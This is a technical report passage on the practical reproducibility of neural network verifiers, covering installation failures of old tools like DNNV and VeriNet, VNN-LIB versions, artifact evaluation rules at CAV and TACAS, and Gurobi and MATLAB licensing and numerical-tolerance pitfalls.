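#### How much the authors' tuning matters

König and colleagues ran all eight verifiers with default settings and didn't run tuned versions for comparison, so their study can't show how much of a competition score comes from tuning. DNNV's copy of VeriNet also lagged behind the original, which may have lowered VeriNet's result.

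Some evidence comes from a master's thesis that König helped to supervise, *Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023). It cites an earlier study in which König and colleagues automatically tuned verifiers based on MILP solvers and ran several configurations in parallel, which cut CPU time by factors of 1.6 to 10.3. Spek tried a similar approach with α,β-CROWN, nnenum, VeriNet and OVAL-BaB, but it mostly failed. After 24 hours of automatic tuning per benchmark, the tuned combination left 808 CIFAR-10 problems unsolved, compared with 430 under default settings.

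Outsiders can't easily tell which settings are valid. Spek worked with between 14 and 40 settings per verifier, and no developer had fully documented which values worked together. When he ran α,β-CROWN with random combinations of its settings, 30% of the runs on MNIST ended in an undefined error.

#### Crashes with default settings

Spek also recorded how often the public September 2023 version of each verifier stopped with an error under its default settings. The published tables count errors together with timeouts, but the two can be separated using his separate error rates. Figures marked "about" are calculated from rounded percentages.

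| CIFAR-10, 3,300 problems | Solved | Out of time | Stopped with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,818 | about 190 | about 290 |
| VeriNet | 2,063 | about 500 | about 740 |
| OVAL-BaB | 1,228 | 2,072 | 0 |
| nnenum | 599 | about 0 | about 2,700 |

nnenum hardly ever ran out of time on these networks. It either solved the problem or crashed, and Spek took this as a sign that it did not support much of the benchmark. On MNIST it had no errors at all. The same weakness may explain part of its low CIFAR-10 score in the earlier study, although the 3 GB memory limit could also have hurt it.

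OVAL-BaB never crashed on any of Spek's three benchmarks, two years after its last competition entry, while nnenum, which has entered every competition, crashed the most. Recent activity clearly doesn't guarantee reliability on someone else's networks. These results come from only one set of benchmarks, though, and after a crash the user at least knows that there is no answer.

#### Later studies

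No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have systematically reinstalled old neural network verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) comes fairly close, since it ran a pool of verifiers on 100 MNIST images. DeepPoly and DeepZ, two methods from ERAN, verified 96 and 94 images, and the complete verifiers verified 97. So at least one implementation of each method still ran six or seven years after the methods first appeared.

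*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) has the more useful design. It tests general software verifiers, which analyse ordinary program code, on code that implements neural networks. The experimenters act as expert users who change few or no settings, and use a new benchmark to test whether these tools have improved over the past few years. Running successive releases of ERAN, VeriNet and Marabou the same way would show how many still install and whether the newer ones solve more problems.

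### Why an old verifier fails to run

Installation can fail at the first step, the download. In April 2026, Auto-Verify, the installer that grew out of Spek's thesis, still offered a command for installing VeriNet, although VeriNet's main repository appears to have been removed or made private. If the command fetches the code from there, it no longer works. Operating-system packages can also disappear from their usual addresses, because Ubuntu moves the packages of expired releases to a separate archive.

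If the code downloads, the installer then fetches the libraries the code needs. Vehicle's developers found that BaB, OVAL and QNNVerifier didn't specify which versions of these libraries to use. Python's installer, pip, usually installs the newest version it can, which may lack a function the verifier calls. The problem can be hard to spot because the installation succeeds and the error appears only when the program calls that function.

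Strict version limits avoid this problem but cause others. According to Ecosyste.ms, DNNV needs NumPy 1.20 or 1.21, an ONNX package from 1.8 to 1.10, and TensorFlow older than 2.8. Those TensorFlow releases don't support Python 3.10, which is probably why DNNV doesn't either. The copy of VeriNet that comes with DNNV requires exactly NumPy 1.19.0 and ONNX 1.7.0, so the two programs can't share an environment.

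Compiled code also depends on the machine. A C++ verifier has to be compatible with the compiler and the system libraries, and GPU code also has to match the graphics card. DNNV's copy of VeriNet uses PyTorch 1.4.0, whose standard builds came out before Nvidia's Ampere cards and contain no code for them. A newer driver doesn't help, because the code is missing from PyTorch itself. *No Soundness in the Real World* lists its graphics card, driver, CUDA, Python and PyTorch, each with a version. Some verifiers also need a solver licence, which can expire while everything else still works.

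#### Reading the network

A verifier that starts may still be unable to read the network. Every ONNX file records which version of the operator set it uses, and new versions add operators or change old ones. DNNV requires version 1.10 or older of the ONNX package, whereas Ladner and colleagues used 1.21.0 to check counterexamples in 2026. Someone with a recently exported network may have to export it again with an older operator set, then check that its outputs haven't changed.

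#### Reading the property, from VNN-LIB 1.0 to 2.0

Roy and colleagues point out that developers implemented incompatible variants of VNN-LIB 1.0, so a property file that worked with one verifier could fail with another.

In version 1.0, the last line of the toy query would be

```
(assert (>= Y_0 3.5))
```

Version 2.0 uses `Y[0]` instead of `Y_0` and adds the network declaration shown earlier. Version 1.0 numbers an image's pixels in a single list, while version 2.0 gives each pixel an index for every dimension, such as `X[0,2]` for row 0, column 2.

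Verifiers whose development stopped before December 2025 can't read version 2.0, and even SobolBox, which competed in 2026, accepted only 1.0. Converting the toy query back takes a minute. A query about two networks is harder to convert, because version 1.0 allows only one network per query. Users previously merged the networks into a single ONNX file, but that meant they verified a file they didn't deploy.

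Version 2.0 should cause less trouble. It has a formal grammar, and the names in a query don't have to match those inside the ONNX file, so a team can export a network again without rewriting its properties. Roy and colleagues also defined the language separately from any one version of ONNX, so when ONNX changes, they only have to update the part that connects the two. A verifier takes the operator set version from the network file, and for now it should report an error if two networks in the same query use different versions.

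The new format could also help Vehicle. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that CAISAR can work with all the leading verifiers because its specifications are easy to translate into VNN-LIB, while Vehicle connects to far fewer. Matthew Daggitt works on both Vehicle and VNN-LIB, so a connection between them seems likely, though it would not solve the packaging problems on Vehicle's list.

### Running DNNV and Planet in late 2026

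DNNV's last release and its published requirements give a fairly clear idea of what a user would have to do to verify the toy network with it today:

1. Install Python 3.7, 3.8 or 3.9. Current Linux systems come with newer versions, so this usually takes an environment manager.
2. Install DNNV 0.6.0 with pip, then install a verifier with DNNV's own installer. For a verifier that uses Gurobi, the user also has to activate a licence by hand.
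3. Export the network with an operator set that ONNX 1.10 can read, using only operators that DNNV supports.
4. Write the property in DNNP, DNNV's own language.

In DNNP, the toy property looks roughly like this:

```
from dnnv.properties import *
N = Network("N")
Forall(x_, Implies(-1 <= x_ <= 1, N(x_) < 3.5))
```

Unlike in VNN-LIB, the user states the property directly and DNNV negates it. To check the property with Planet, the user would enter `dnnv toy.dnnp --network N toy.onnx --planet`. Actually installing DNNV could reveal other problems, since several of its dependencies, including PyTorch and SciPy, have no version limits.

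Running Planet without DNNV takes more work, because its dependencies are Ubuntu 17.04 packages. The user can start a container with that release, point it to Ubuntu's archive of old releases and build Planet there, or use current packages and fix any code the newer compiler rejects. Either way, the user must then write the network and the property in RLV.

DNNV's developers published a Docker image that contains DNNV and every supported verifier that doesn't need Gurobi. Planet, a verifier from 2017, uses the free solver GLPK, so it should be included. If the image is still available, it is probably the easiest way to run Planet, although DNNV's last release was in 2022.

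An engineer with an ordinary ReLU network has little reason to do any of this, because all the verifiers in the 2026 competition read ONNX directly, but a researcher who needs Planet as a baseline might. A coding agent could now do much of the tedious work, such as finding compatible library versions. The studies that counted failures predate agents good enough for this. The researcher would still have to check that the repaired program gives the published answers, since a changed library can alter a result without causing an error.

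### Containers, lock files and wrappers

A container is the best remedy for someone who wants the old results. It preserves the system libraries and Python version, so only the processor, kernel and any GPU driver depend on the host machine. It is less useful for new work, because the verifier inside still can't read newer networks or VNN-LIB 2.0. The image is safer to keep than the Dockerfile used to build it, because rebuilding requires downloading everything again. DNNV's Dockerfile starts from Ubuntu 20.04, which left standard support in 2025.

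Lock files take less effort. They record the exact version of every library in a working installation, including those the developers didn't list themselves. The VeriNet copy in DNNV lists 11 libraries, seven of them without a version, while its lock file gives exact versions for 37. A user can recreate the Python environment from the lock file as long as PyPI keeps the old packages and the user can find a matching version of Python. The lock file doesn't cover the compiler, the driver or the licence.

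Common formats do the most to reduce the work of connecting verifiers. About 2,000 of DNNV's 8,400 lines of code are there only to connect the 13 verifiers, and much of that code would be unnecessary if they all read the same files. VNN-LIB 2.0 also defines standard commands for running a verifier, which the competition's organisers hope to adopt next year. However, someone has to add support for a format to each verifier, so common formats do little for verifiers that no one maintains.

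Wrappers are popular because they help immediately. *DeepSaucer* (2018) describes an early one that paired each verification script with a second script that set up its environment. DeepSaucer ran on Python 3.6, which lost support at the end of 2021. DNNV was the next well-known attempt. By 2023, Spek was describing it as infrequently updated and giving this as one reason for writing Auto-Verify.

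Auto-Verify has an automatic installation test that other projects could copy. Whenever someone changes an important branch of the code, the test creates a new container and installs Auto-Verify and all four verifiers in it. This should reveal a broken installation before a user encounters it, though someone still has to fix it. The test runs only when Auto-Verify's own code changes, so if nobody changes that code for a year, a verifier could break without anyone noticing.

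Auto-Verify itself now needs maintenance. It runs only on Linux, and its instructions in April 2026 were for Python 3.10, whose security support was due to end that October. Another package, VERONA, uses Auto-Verify to run the same four verifiers, according to ADA Research's *How to guides*. A researcher who runs α,β-CROWN through VERONA relies on both wrappers, Miniconda and α,β-CROWN's own dependencies, and different people maintain most of these.

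## What artifact evaluation at CAV and TACAS checks

Many of the faults that stop outsiders from running an old verifier, such as missing library versions, already exist when its paper is published. Artifact evaluation is the research community's main attempt to find them at that point. A committee of volunteers downloads the authors' package, tries to run it and awards badges that appear on the paper's first page. CAV (Computer Aided Verification) and TACAS (Tools and Algorithms for the Construction and Analysis of Systems), the two main verification conferences, both do this.

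### From package to badge

According to CAV's *Artifact Evaluation*, authors for the 2026 conference had ten days after the paper decision to submit a zip file, which normally held a virtual machine or Docker image, instructions and a licence. At least two committee members then tried the package on their own machines. For the first six days they only installed it and ran a short "smoke test", without checking results. Authors had five days to fix technical faults, and the reviewers then had 16 days to compare the output with the paper. If the full experiments took days or weeks, CAV asked for a representative subset that would run in about eight hours on a laptop.

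TACAS evaluates the artifacts of tool papers earlier than CAV does. ETAPS's *TACAS 2026* set the artifact deadline two weeks after the paper deadline, so the committee's findings could influence the decision on the paper. Authors had less chance to repair a package than at CAV, because the chairs could allow one round of questions and answers but no new files. The package had to run as a Docker image or on a standard virtual machine. TACAS archived that machine so that later readers can start the same system. It uses Ubuntu 25.04, whose nine months of support ended before the conference, but this matters little to someone rerunning old results offline.

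The badges follow ACM's definitions, which ETAPS spells out:

| Badge | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Available | The package is in a permanent public archive. It need not work. |
| Functional | The package is complete, has documentation and runs. |
| Reusable | Others could also adapt the package to new purposes. |

CAV and TACAS award only these three badges. ETAPS also has badges for reproduced and replicated results, but it advises committees to be careful with "Reproduced" because that badge requires a later study, and a few weeks of review may not count as one. A package that is partly inconsistent with its paper can still earn the Available badge.

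The share of a paper's results that an artifact must reproduce has varied. Under CAV's 2018 *Artifact Evaluation Criteria*, reviewers scored coverage, instructions and quality from 1 to 5. An artifact was "repeatable" if it averaged 3 with no score of 1, and reproducing half of the relevant figures and tables was enough for a 3 on coverage. TACAS 2026 expected a Functional artifact to reproduce all or almost all of the key results. Comparing badges from different years therefore requires checking the rules for each.

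For the Available badge, authors deposit the package in an archive such as Zenodo, which assigns it a permanent identifier (DOI). GitHub doesn't qualify. TACAS explains that a company can shut down a code-hosting site at any time, as happened with Google Code. The DOI should lead to the exact version behind the paper's results, and the paper should link separately to the current tool. This would fix β-CROWN's instructions, which point readers to the latest α,β-CROWN without specifying a version.

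Archives seem to preserve the files. D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys*, checked the addresses of artifacts from EuroSys, a computer systems conference, and found nearly all of them still available. One had disappeared from Zenodo at the uploader's request. The check tested only whether each address responded, not whether anyone could still run the software.

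### Tool papers, required and optional

TACAS has evaluated artifacts since 2018. For 2025, it required them for tool papers. It also accepted Docker images for the first time and let artifacts download outside libraries if the authors fixed the library versions. This made artifacts easier to prepare, but those that download libraries depend on the downloads remaining available. Tool papers must still include artifacts for 2027, according to ETAPS's *TACAS 2027*. The committee is reviewing that edition's artifacts, with decisions due on 22 December 2026.

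CAV has changed its rules more often:

| CAV edition | Artifact for a tool paper |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Required with the first submission of the paper |
| 2022 | Required after provisional acceptance, and had to pass |
| 2024 | Required |
| 2025 | Required after provisional acceptance, and had to pass |
| 2026 | Optional, with no effect on acceptance |
| 2027 | Required, and must pass unless the chairs grant an exemption |

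CAV (2025) announced the 2026 change in its call for papers without giving a reason. In the same call, it introduced a two-stage paper review, citing the growing number of submissions. Workload could explain both changes, but CAV has not said so. Authors still faced some pressure to submit an artifact, since they had to state in advance whether they planned to, and the paper's reviewers could see their answer.

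CAV's *Call for Papers* for 2027 restores the requirement for tool papers after one year, again without giving a reason. At two smaller conferences, ATVA's *Artifact Evaluation* for 2025 and SPIN's *Artifact Evaluation* for 2026 also make acceptance of full tool papers depend on a Functional badge. The gap at CAV still matters to readers because the 2026 proceedings contain 21 short tool papers, according to CAV's *Computer Aided Verification*, and nobody was required to run the tools in them.

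The Marabou 2.0 paper appeared at CAV 2024, which reviewed artifacts between 8 April and 10 May. If CAV classed it as a tool paper, as its content suggests, at least two reviewers from outside the project probably got Marabou running that spring. That is good evidence that the 2024 version could be run, but it doesn't show whether anyone maintains Marabou in late 2026.

Much of the work on bound propagation never went through this process, because it appeared at machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS, which published CROWN and β-CROWN, has authors fill in a checklist that covers access to code, but no committee has to run the code. SIGOPS's *Lessons from Five Years of Artifact Evaluation at EuroSys* notes that machine learning relies on separate reproducibility challenges, in which volunteers try to repeat published results. A NeurIPS paper's lack of a badge therefore doesn't indicate that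 its code is worse than a CAV tool's.

### GPUs, licences and long runs

Artifact evaluation at CAV and TACAS suits programs that run on a laptop with free software. But many of the best neural network verifiers need a GPU, and some need Gurobi or MATLAB, whose licences authors usually can't include in a package.

CAV suggests replacing commercial software with a free equivalent and letting reviewers switch to the commercial version if they have a licence. This can change a verifier's results, because a slower LP solver leaves less time for splitting, so the verifier solves fewer instances within the time limit. Running a GPU verifier on a CPU has the same effect. CAV warns that if such changes make the results inconsistent with the trends in the paper, the committee can't award the Functional badge, even if authors and reviewers have done their best.

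Long runs are also a problem. The time limits in VNN-COMP 2026 add up to 147.5 hours for one tool, so if every instance ran to its limit, an eight-hour subset would cover only about 5% of a comparable experiment. A subset of easy problems could cover much more, but those are the problems on which the verifier is least likely to fail. Network size is less of an obstacle, because the largest competition network so far, with about 138 million parameters, takes up roughly 550 MB at four bytes per parameter.

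TACAS can exempt a tool paper from submitting an artifact, from using the standard machine or from earning both required badges. It lists GPUs, extreme resource needs and licensing among the possible reasons. A TACAS tool paper on a GPU verifier may therefore lack a badge because the chairs exempted it rather than because its artifact failed evaluation.

The EuroSys chairs have had the same trouble with hardware. D'Elia and colleagues report that several artifacts may be reproducible only on the authors' own machines. Some institutions forbid outside access to their machines, and even where reviewers can log in, a test on a system the authors control is less convincing. EuroSys reviewers have also used free academic clouds, which would suit neural network verifiers if enough GPUs were available.

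An entry in VNN-COMP is probably better evidence that somebody else could install a GPU verifier than a badge is, because the organisers run the verifier's installation script on a rented GPU machine. But the competition uses its own benchmarks, so it doesn't check the results in the verifier's paper.

### Short deadlines and new reviewers

Artifact evaluation usually has to fit between the decision on a paper and the deadline for its final version. At EuroSys, reviewers had 60 days after artifact submission in the main round of 2021 but only 20 in the last round for 2025. D'Elia and colleagues think neither date can easily move, because publishers set the deadline for final versions and program committees already struggle to review a rising number of submissions before the decision date.

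Turnover makes artifact evaluation harder. EuroSys appoints its artifact chairs for a single edition, and they leave no written record for their successors. Of the 98 committee members in 2025, only 11 had served in 2024. The security conferences NDSS and USENIX Security appoint chairs for overlapping two-year terms, which preserves more experience but requires more work from each chair.

TACAS retains a much larger share of its reviewers. Of the 84 members of its 2026 artifact committee, 45 also served in 2025. Returning reviewers are more likely to recognise a package that will work only on its authors' computer, although experience doesn't help if they lack a GPU the package needs.

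The EuroSys chairs eventually want to make artifact evaluation mandatory, with exceptions, and to tie its outcome to paper acceptance, especially for tool-based research. They published this position in 2025, the year CAV announced that it was dropping its own version of the rule. CAV has since reversed that decision, so the chairs' position seems more likely to last for tool papers.

### Do the packages still run years later?

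The most detailed recent evidence comes from software engineering. Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, studied packages from ICSE, a leading conference in that field. They found 796 from 2015 to 2024 that were still online and contained something to run. Two of the researchers, both experienced developers, spent about 650 hours trying to run a random sample of 100, spread across those years.

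| Outcome | Packages, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ran completely | 40 |
| of which without any changes | 13 |
| Ran in part | 24 |
| Did not run | 36 |
| Fully reproduced the paper's results | 14 |

Of the 60 packages that did not run completely, 55 had problems with the environment, usually because the authors had not specified the operating system, hardware or library versions, and 42 had inadequate documentation. In one package, a Docker command lacked the option that gives a container access to the GPU. This caused a misleading "division by zero" error that took five hours to trace.

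Age explains only part of why packages failed to run. None of the four packages from 2015 and 2016 ran, but 8 of the 11 from 2021 did, compared with 7 of the 22 from 2024. If age were the main cause, the newest packages should have done best. The yearly samples are small, but many of these packages were probably incomplete from the start. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run the same package at publication and again some years later.

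The 40% figure is probably too pessimistic for CAV and TACAS. Muttakin and colleagues did not restrict their sample to packages that had passed an evaluation. CAV and TACAS also ask for an image or a standard machine, which settles many of the details that the ICSE packages left out. Of the packages with all five kinds of documentation the researchers looked for, including system requirements and steps for checking the results, 86% ran.

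A badge does not guarantee that an artifact will work for other users. Muttakin and colleagues describe an ICSE 2023 artifact with both Available and Reusable badges that crashed when a user tried it. A committee can miss a fault that appears only on a different machine or after a longer run.

No similar study seems to exist for CAV or TACAS packages, or for neural network verifiers in particular. Starting one would take fairly little work. TACAS keeps a list of its papers' artifacts, and CAV's *Artifact Evaluation* for 2025 required a smoke test that takes only a few minutes. Repeating those tests every year would show when packages stop working, without the need to rerun every experiment.

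### How software verification keeps old tools running

Researchers who verify ordinary programs preserve their tools more systematically. The Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, has run alongside TACAS since 2012. Beyer and Strejček (2025), who chair it, report that every competing tool is openly available on Zenodo. A public catalogue, FM-Tools, lists each tool's essential information, and developers announce a new version by proposing a change to the tool's entry.

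For the 2026 edition, Beyer and Strejček counted 74 tools in the verification track, but only 38 were active. The archive presumably allows the organisers to include the other 36. VNN-COMP's rankings, by contrast, cover only the tools that teams enter that year, so they don't show how MN-BaB or VeriNet would compare with the 2026 entrants.

In *Reproduction Report for SV-COMP 2023*, Gerhold and Hartmanns (2023) independently tested the usability of the SV-COMP archive by rerunning a selection of the competition from the archived tools, problems and scripts. Scores changed slightly, but the rankings they checked stayed the same. One tool's results in one category were wrong, which they attributed to a probable script error or their own mistake.

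They used the organiser's own cluster because the full competition had taken 1,114 days of processor time, and the organiser had to send them instructions and then corrections. They also did the work within months of the original runs. Their result is good evidence that the archive was complete, but it doesn't show that someone could run the tools on other machines ten years later.

VNN-COMP could copy much of this. Its 2026 evaluation platform can already install a verifier inside a Docker container. The organisers could save each container after a successful run and deposit it on Zenodo. They could make this deposit a condition for the competition papers that VNN-COMP began inviting teams to publish with SAIV, a symposium held alongside CAV.

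Getting old verifiers to run again would be much harder than paying for the machine time. Of the 30 tools that have ever entered the competition, 17 were absent in 2026. At the earlier upper estimate of $440 for a complete run, testing all 17 would cost at most about $7,500. But most were never saved in this form, as far as the competition reports show, and many can't read the newer benchmarks.

Licensing terms and dependence on GPUs would limit even a new archive. PyRAT is closed source, so its developers would have to permit redistribution, and users of a verifier that needs Gurobi would have to supply their own Gurobi licence. Old GPU code may not run on new cards, even in a container, but keeping a CPU version of each verifier would still let people check old answers, though slowly.

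Someone would have to run the archive as well. SV-COMP relies on a cluster administered by its organiser's group in Munich, and it set up an organisation committee only in 2025, according to *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (2025). If the Munich group stopped its work, the copies on Zenodo would remain, but someone else would have to take over the yearly reruns.

### What a badge tells a later user

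A Functional badge is good evidence that at least two people outside the team ran the package and found its results close enough to the paper's, which is useful to know about a doctoral student's prototype. An engineer who wants to use the verifier on a new network also needs to know whether its answers are correct, and reviewers can easily miss errors in them.

Suppose a bug makes a verifier read the limit x₁ ≤ 1 in the toy network as x₁ ≤ 0. Within that smaller region y never exceeds 1, so the verifier can answer unsat for the property y < 1.5, even though the input (1, 0) gives y = 2. The wrong answer would appear in the paper, and the artifact could still earn its badge because reviewers would get the same answer when they ran the package.

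CAV tried to address this in 2025 by requiring authors to document how they had tested correctness, for example by comparing their tool's output with another's. Such a comparison could well have exposed the bug. The 2026 criteria are more detailed but no longer explicitly include this requirement, although ACM's general definition of Functional still requires evidence of verification and validation.

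A Functional badge also mostly doesn't cover new inputs. At CAV 2026, the licence for an Available package didn't have to allow people to run it on other benchmarks. The Reusable badge is more useful here because reviewers consider whether the licence allows reuse, the instructions go beyond the paper and the tool works outside its container. They also ask whether the libraries are up to date, but only at the time of the review.

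Committees don't normally check an artifact again after evaluating it. D'Elia and colleagues ask whether a paper should lose its Available badge when someone removes the artifact, and leave the decision to the community. An engineer can use the archived package as a reference copy by installing it, confirming that it still gives the published answers, and then running the same problems on the current version to see whether anything has changed.

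## Dependence on Gurobi and MATLAB

People cannot run an artifact without the licence it needs, even if it is complete and well documented. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition require or can optionally use Gurobi, a commercial solver, or MATLAB, a commercial programming environment. Gurobi handles a clearly separate part of a verifier's work, so a developer can replace it with another solver. CORA and NNV are written in MATLAB, so moving away from it means rewriting the verifier, as NNV's developers did with n2v.

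### Describing a ReLU to a solver

Bound propagation is fast but loses information at each layer. When its bounds are too loose to decide a property, a verifier can pass the problem to an LP or MILP solver, which solves for all the neurons together.

These solvers accept only linear constraints, and a ReLU isn't linear. The usual remedy is an extra variable, a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Let x be the value that enters the ReLU, z the value that leaves it, and l and u the lower and upper limits on x. If l is negative and u is positive, four constraints describe the neuron exactly:

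- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ x
- z ≤ x − l(1 − a)
- z ≤ u·a

If l = −1 and u = 1, the last two constraints become z ≤ x + 1 − a and z ≤ a. All the constraints together then force z = x when a = 1 and z = 0 when a = 0.

A MILP solver usually starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary LP. Adding the last two constraints gives 2z ≤ x + 1, or z ≤ (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 this allows z as high as 0.5, although the real neuron outputs 0. The solver removes such errors by fixing a at 0 in one case and 1 in another, which is branch and bound again. For limits l and u, the same steps give z ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). With limits of −2 and 2, this upper bound is x/2 + 1, the same one CROWN used on the toy network.

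A neuron that is always on or always off needs no binary variable. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) used Gurobi for verification and found that solving time depended mainly on how many neurons still needed a binary variable. Tighter bounds on each neuron's input took longer to compute but gave Gurobi an easier problem.

Wu and colleagues describe three optional uses of Gurobi in Marabou. It can tighten the bounds on individual neurons, replace Marabou's own LP solver during the search, or solve the whole problem as a MILP. They offer the third option because Gurobi and Marabou's own search can do well on different problems.

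### What counts as zero

Gurobi computes with rounded numbers, so it has to accept solutions that are slightly wrong. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, a solution may by default break a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, and a whole-number variable may be up to 10⁻⁵ from a whole number.

This can cause errors because the last ReLU constraint multiplies a by u. If a neuron's bounds are loose, u might be 10,000. A value of a = 10⁻⁵ still counts as zero, but the constraint becomes z ≤ 10,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.1, so a switched-off neuron may output 0.1, and later layers may multiply that by large weights. With u = 10, the error could be at most 0.0001, so tight bounds improve accuracy as well as speed.

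This kind of error adds solutions that the real network doesn't have. It can produce a false counterexample, which someone can expose by running the network, or leave a true property unproved. Missing a real solution is more dangerous, because the verifier then wrongly returns unsat.

Gurobi's guide gives an example of this. It takes a problem with 2,172 variables, which Gurobi solves in 0.03 seconds, and changes the units of the variables at random, which makes no mathematical difference. When the units change by up to a factor of a thousand, Gurobi finds the same answer. With factors of up to ten million, it still finds that answer, but only after 12,023 extra steps and several warnings. With factors of up to a hundred million, it stops almost immediately and reports "Infeasible or unbounded model".

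Variables in a verification problem normally have bounds, which rules out "unbounded", so a verifier could reasonably treat this result as unsat. Gurobi says the behaviour is not a bug and comes partly from using fixed tolerances on numbers of very different sizes. A well-designed verifier wouldn't create a problem this extreme, but loose bounds do put large coefficients next to small weights.

Properties that only just hold are also risky. The constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰ have no exact solution, but x = 0 satisfies both within the tolerance, so Gurobi could report the problem as either feasible or infeasible. Gurobi suggests rerunning the problem with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ to check whether it is this close to the boundary.

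*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) concluded that no complete floating-point verifier of the time offered a guarantee. It suggests using an exact MILP solver, but the rest of the verifier's arithmetic would also have to be exact, and the proof would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which common deep-learning libraries don't provide. It also suggests a solver that always rounds in the safe direction, which seems more practical.

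### Marabou and the vision transformers

A wrong "infeasible" result has already affected a competition entry. In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of vision transformers, which multiply computed values together (a *bilinear* operation) and use softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. Marabou computed bounds for these networks and then passed the problem to Gurobi. According to *SoundnessBench* (2024), Marabou reported that every property in the benchmark held.

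The α,β-CROWN team discovered that these answers were unsound. Brix and colleagues explain in the 2023 competition report that Gurobi could return "Infeasible" where counterexamples were expected. The scoring couldn't have revealed this, because no participant found a counterexample to any property in the benchmark.

The report doesn't establish whether the fault was in Gurobi or in the problem Marabou passed to it. Marabou can encode a ReLU exactly for Gurobi, but Wu and colleagues explain that it can only encode functions such as softmax more loosely. A correct loose encoding still includes every real solution, so a real counterexample could be lost only if Marabou's bounds or encoding were wrong, or if Gurobi made a numerical error.

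A numerical error is plausible because softmax uses exponentials, which can produce numbers of very different sizes. A programming mistake in Marabou is at least as plausible. Outsiders can check Marabou's open code, but they can't trace what happened inside Gurobi's solver because Gurobi supplies it only as compiled code.

A year later, Brix and colleagues reported that the Marabou team was still looking into the problem, and Marabou didn't enter the vision-transformer benchmark. The known fault affects only networks of this kind, so it is not a reason to distrust Marabou's answers on ordinary ReLU networks.

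### Which of the 2026 entrants need a licence

Ladner and colleagues reproduce each team's description of its own tool. These descriptions don't always match the organisers' summary table, which lists no outside licence for vibecheck, Bright or nnenum.

| Place | Tool | Licence in the team's description | Licence in the summary table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Gurobi, for certain benchmarks | Gurobi |
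| 2 | vibecheck | Gurobi | None |
| 3 | PyRAT | Its own closed licence from CEA | The same |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Gurobi | Gurobi |
| 5 | NNV | MATLAB | MATLAB |
| 6 | CORA | MATLAB | MATLAB |
| 7 | Bright | Gurobi | None |
| 8 | n2v | None | None |
| 9 | SuperSimple | None | None |
| 10 | ACT | Gurobi, optional | Gurobi, optional |
| 11 | nnenum | Gurobi, optional | None |
| 12 | SobolBox | None | None |
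| 13 | Agate | None | None |

The seven best tools all need a licence for at least some problems, and n2v, in eighth place, is the best tool that doesn't. Gurobi probably isn't the main reason for the leading tools' success, since much of their computation is bound propagation on a GPU.

The overall share has hardly changed in five years. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) list five of 12 tools as using Gurobi, one as using MATLAB and one as using Xpress, another commercial solver. Only three of those 12 tools entered in 2026, and five of the other ten entrants that year name Gurobi or MATLAB.

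α,β-CROWN seems to depend on Gurobi less than it did. In 2021 it needed a licence for four of its nine benchmarks, and in 2023 for only one. Its developers explained in 2021 that they didn't use an LP solver to tighten bounds because α-CROWN could do better when it tuned the bounds of all layers together. They kept the MILP solver, which they still use on smaller networks.

### Gurobi's licences

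Gurobi gives free licences with no size limit to students, faculty and staff of degree-granting institutions, but only for research, teaching and coursework. There are three main kinds:

| | Named-user | Web License Service (WLS) | University site licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts for | Up to 1 year | 90 days | 1 year |
| Machines | One | Any | Any on the university's network |
| Works in a container | No | Yes | Yes, except for the licence server |
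| Needs the internet while running | No | Yes | No |
| Simultaneous runs | Allowed | Two by default | As many as the server has licences for |

All three licences can be renewed as long as the user or university remains eligible. The WLS licence suits the competition's rented machines, where each team's script has to fetch any licence the tool needs. But Gurobi forbids users to share its keys, so researchers can't include one in an artifact, and each reviewer needs a separate licence.

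Gurobi's licence terms also make older verifiers harder to preserve. WLS requires Gurobi 10 or later, but ERAN's instructions specify version 9.1.2. An academic who wants to keep ERAN in a container with its original solver can't use WLS or a named-user licence, so the remaining option is the university's site licence.

The Python package for Gurobi includes a free trial licence. Gurobi's *Pricing and Licensing* limits it to non-commercial use and to problems with 2,000 variables and 2,000 linear constraints, or 200 variables if the problem has quadratic terms. With the encoding above, each undecided ReLU needs three variables and four constraints, counting the equation for its input and treating z ≥ 0 as a variable bound, so the licence allows at most about 500 such neurons. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and would fit, but a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 input values, which exceeds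 the variable limit before any neurons are encoded.

The trial licence also expires. An example message on Gurobi's support site shows an expiry date of 24 November 2025. Installing an old version of the package from a lock file may therefore install an expired licence.

Doctoral students can't renew an academic licence after they graduate. Gurobi offers recent graduates a free one-year, single-user licence at their new employer. They must have graduated within the past 24 months and previously held an academic licence, and each department of a company can have only one of these free licences. After the year ends, the employer has to pay.

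Companies can first test Gurobi on their own problems with a free trial that has no size limit. Commercial licences are yearly subscriptions priced by quote. The cheapest suitable type depends on how the company runs the verifier. A named-user licence covers one engineer on one machine, but a server that automatically reruns proofs after each retraining needs a single-machine, floating or cloud-managed licence.

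### MATLAB's licences

MathWorks' *Program Offering Guide* (2026) allows university staff and visiting researchers to use a university's MATLAB for non-commercial academic research, while enrolled students may use it for their courses and studies. One type of licence is for teaching only, so a lecturer with that licence could demonstrate NNV in class but couldn't use it for a paper. Students can also get their own licence, which covers one physical computer and excludes commercial, professional and government work.

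Someone who leaves a university no longer qualifies for MATLAB under its licence, and a company needs a standard licence. An individual standard licence lets one person install MATLAB on four computers and use it on two at once. The licence can also cover a shared automated server, but only if the company uses it for nothing else. Concurrent and enterprise licences don't have this restriction.

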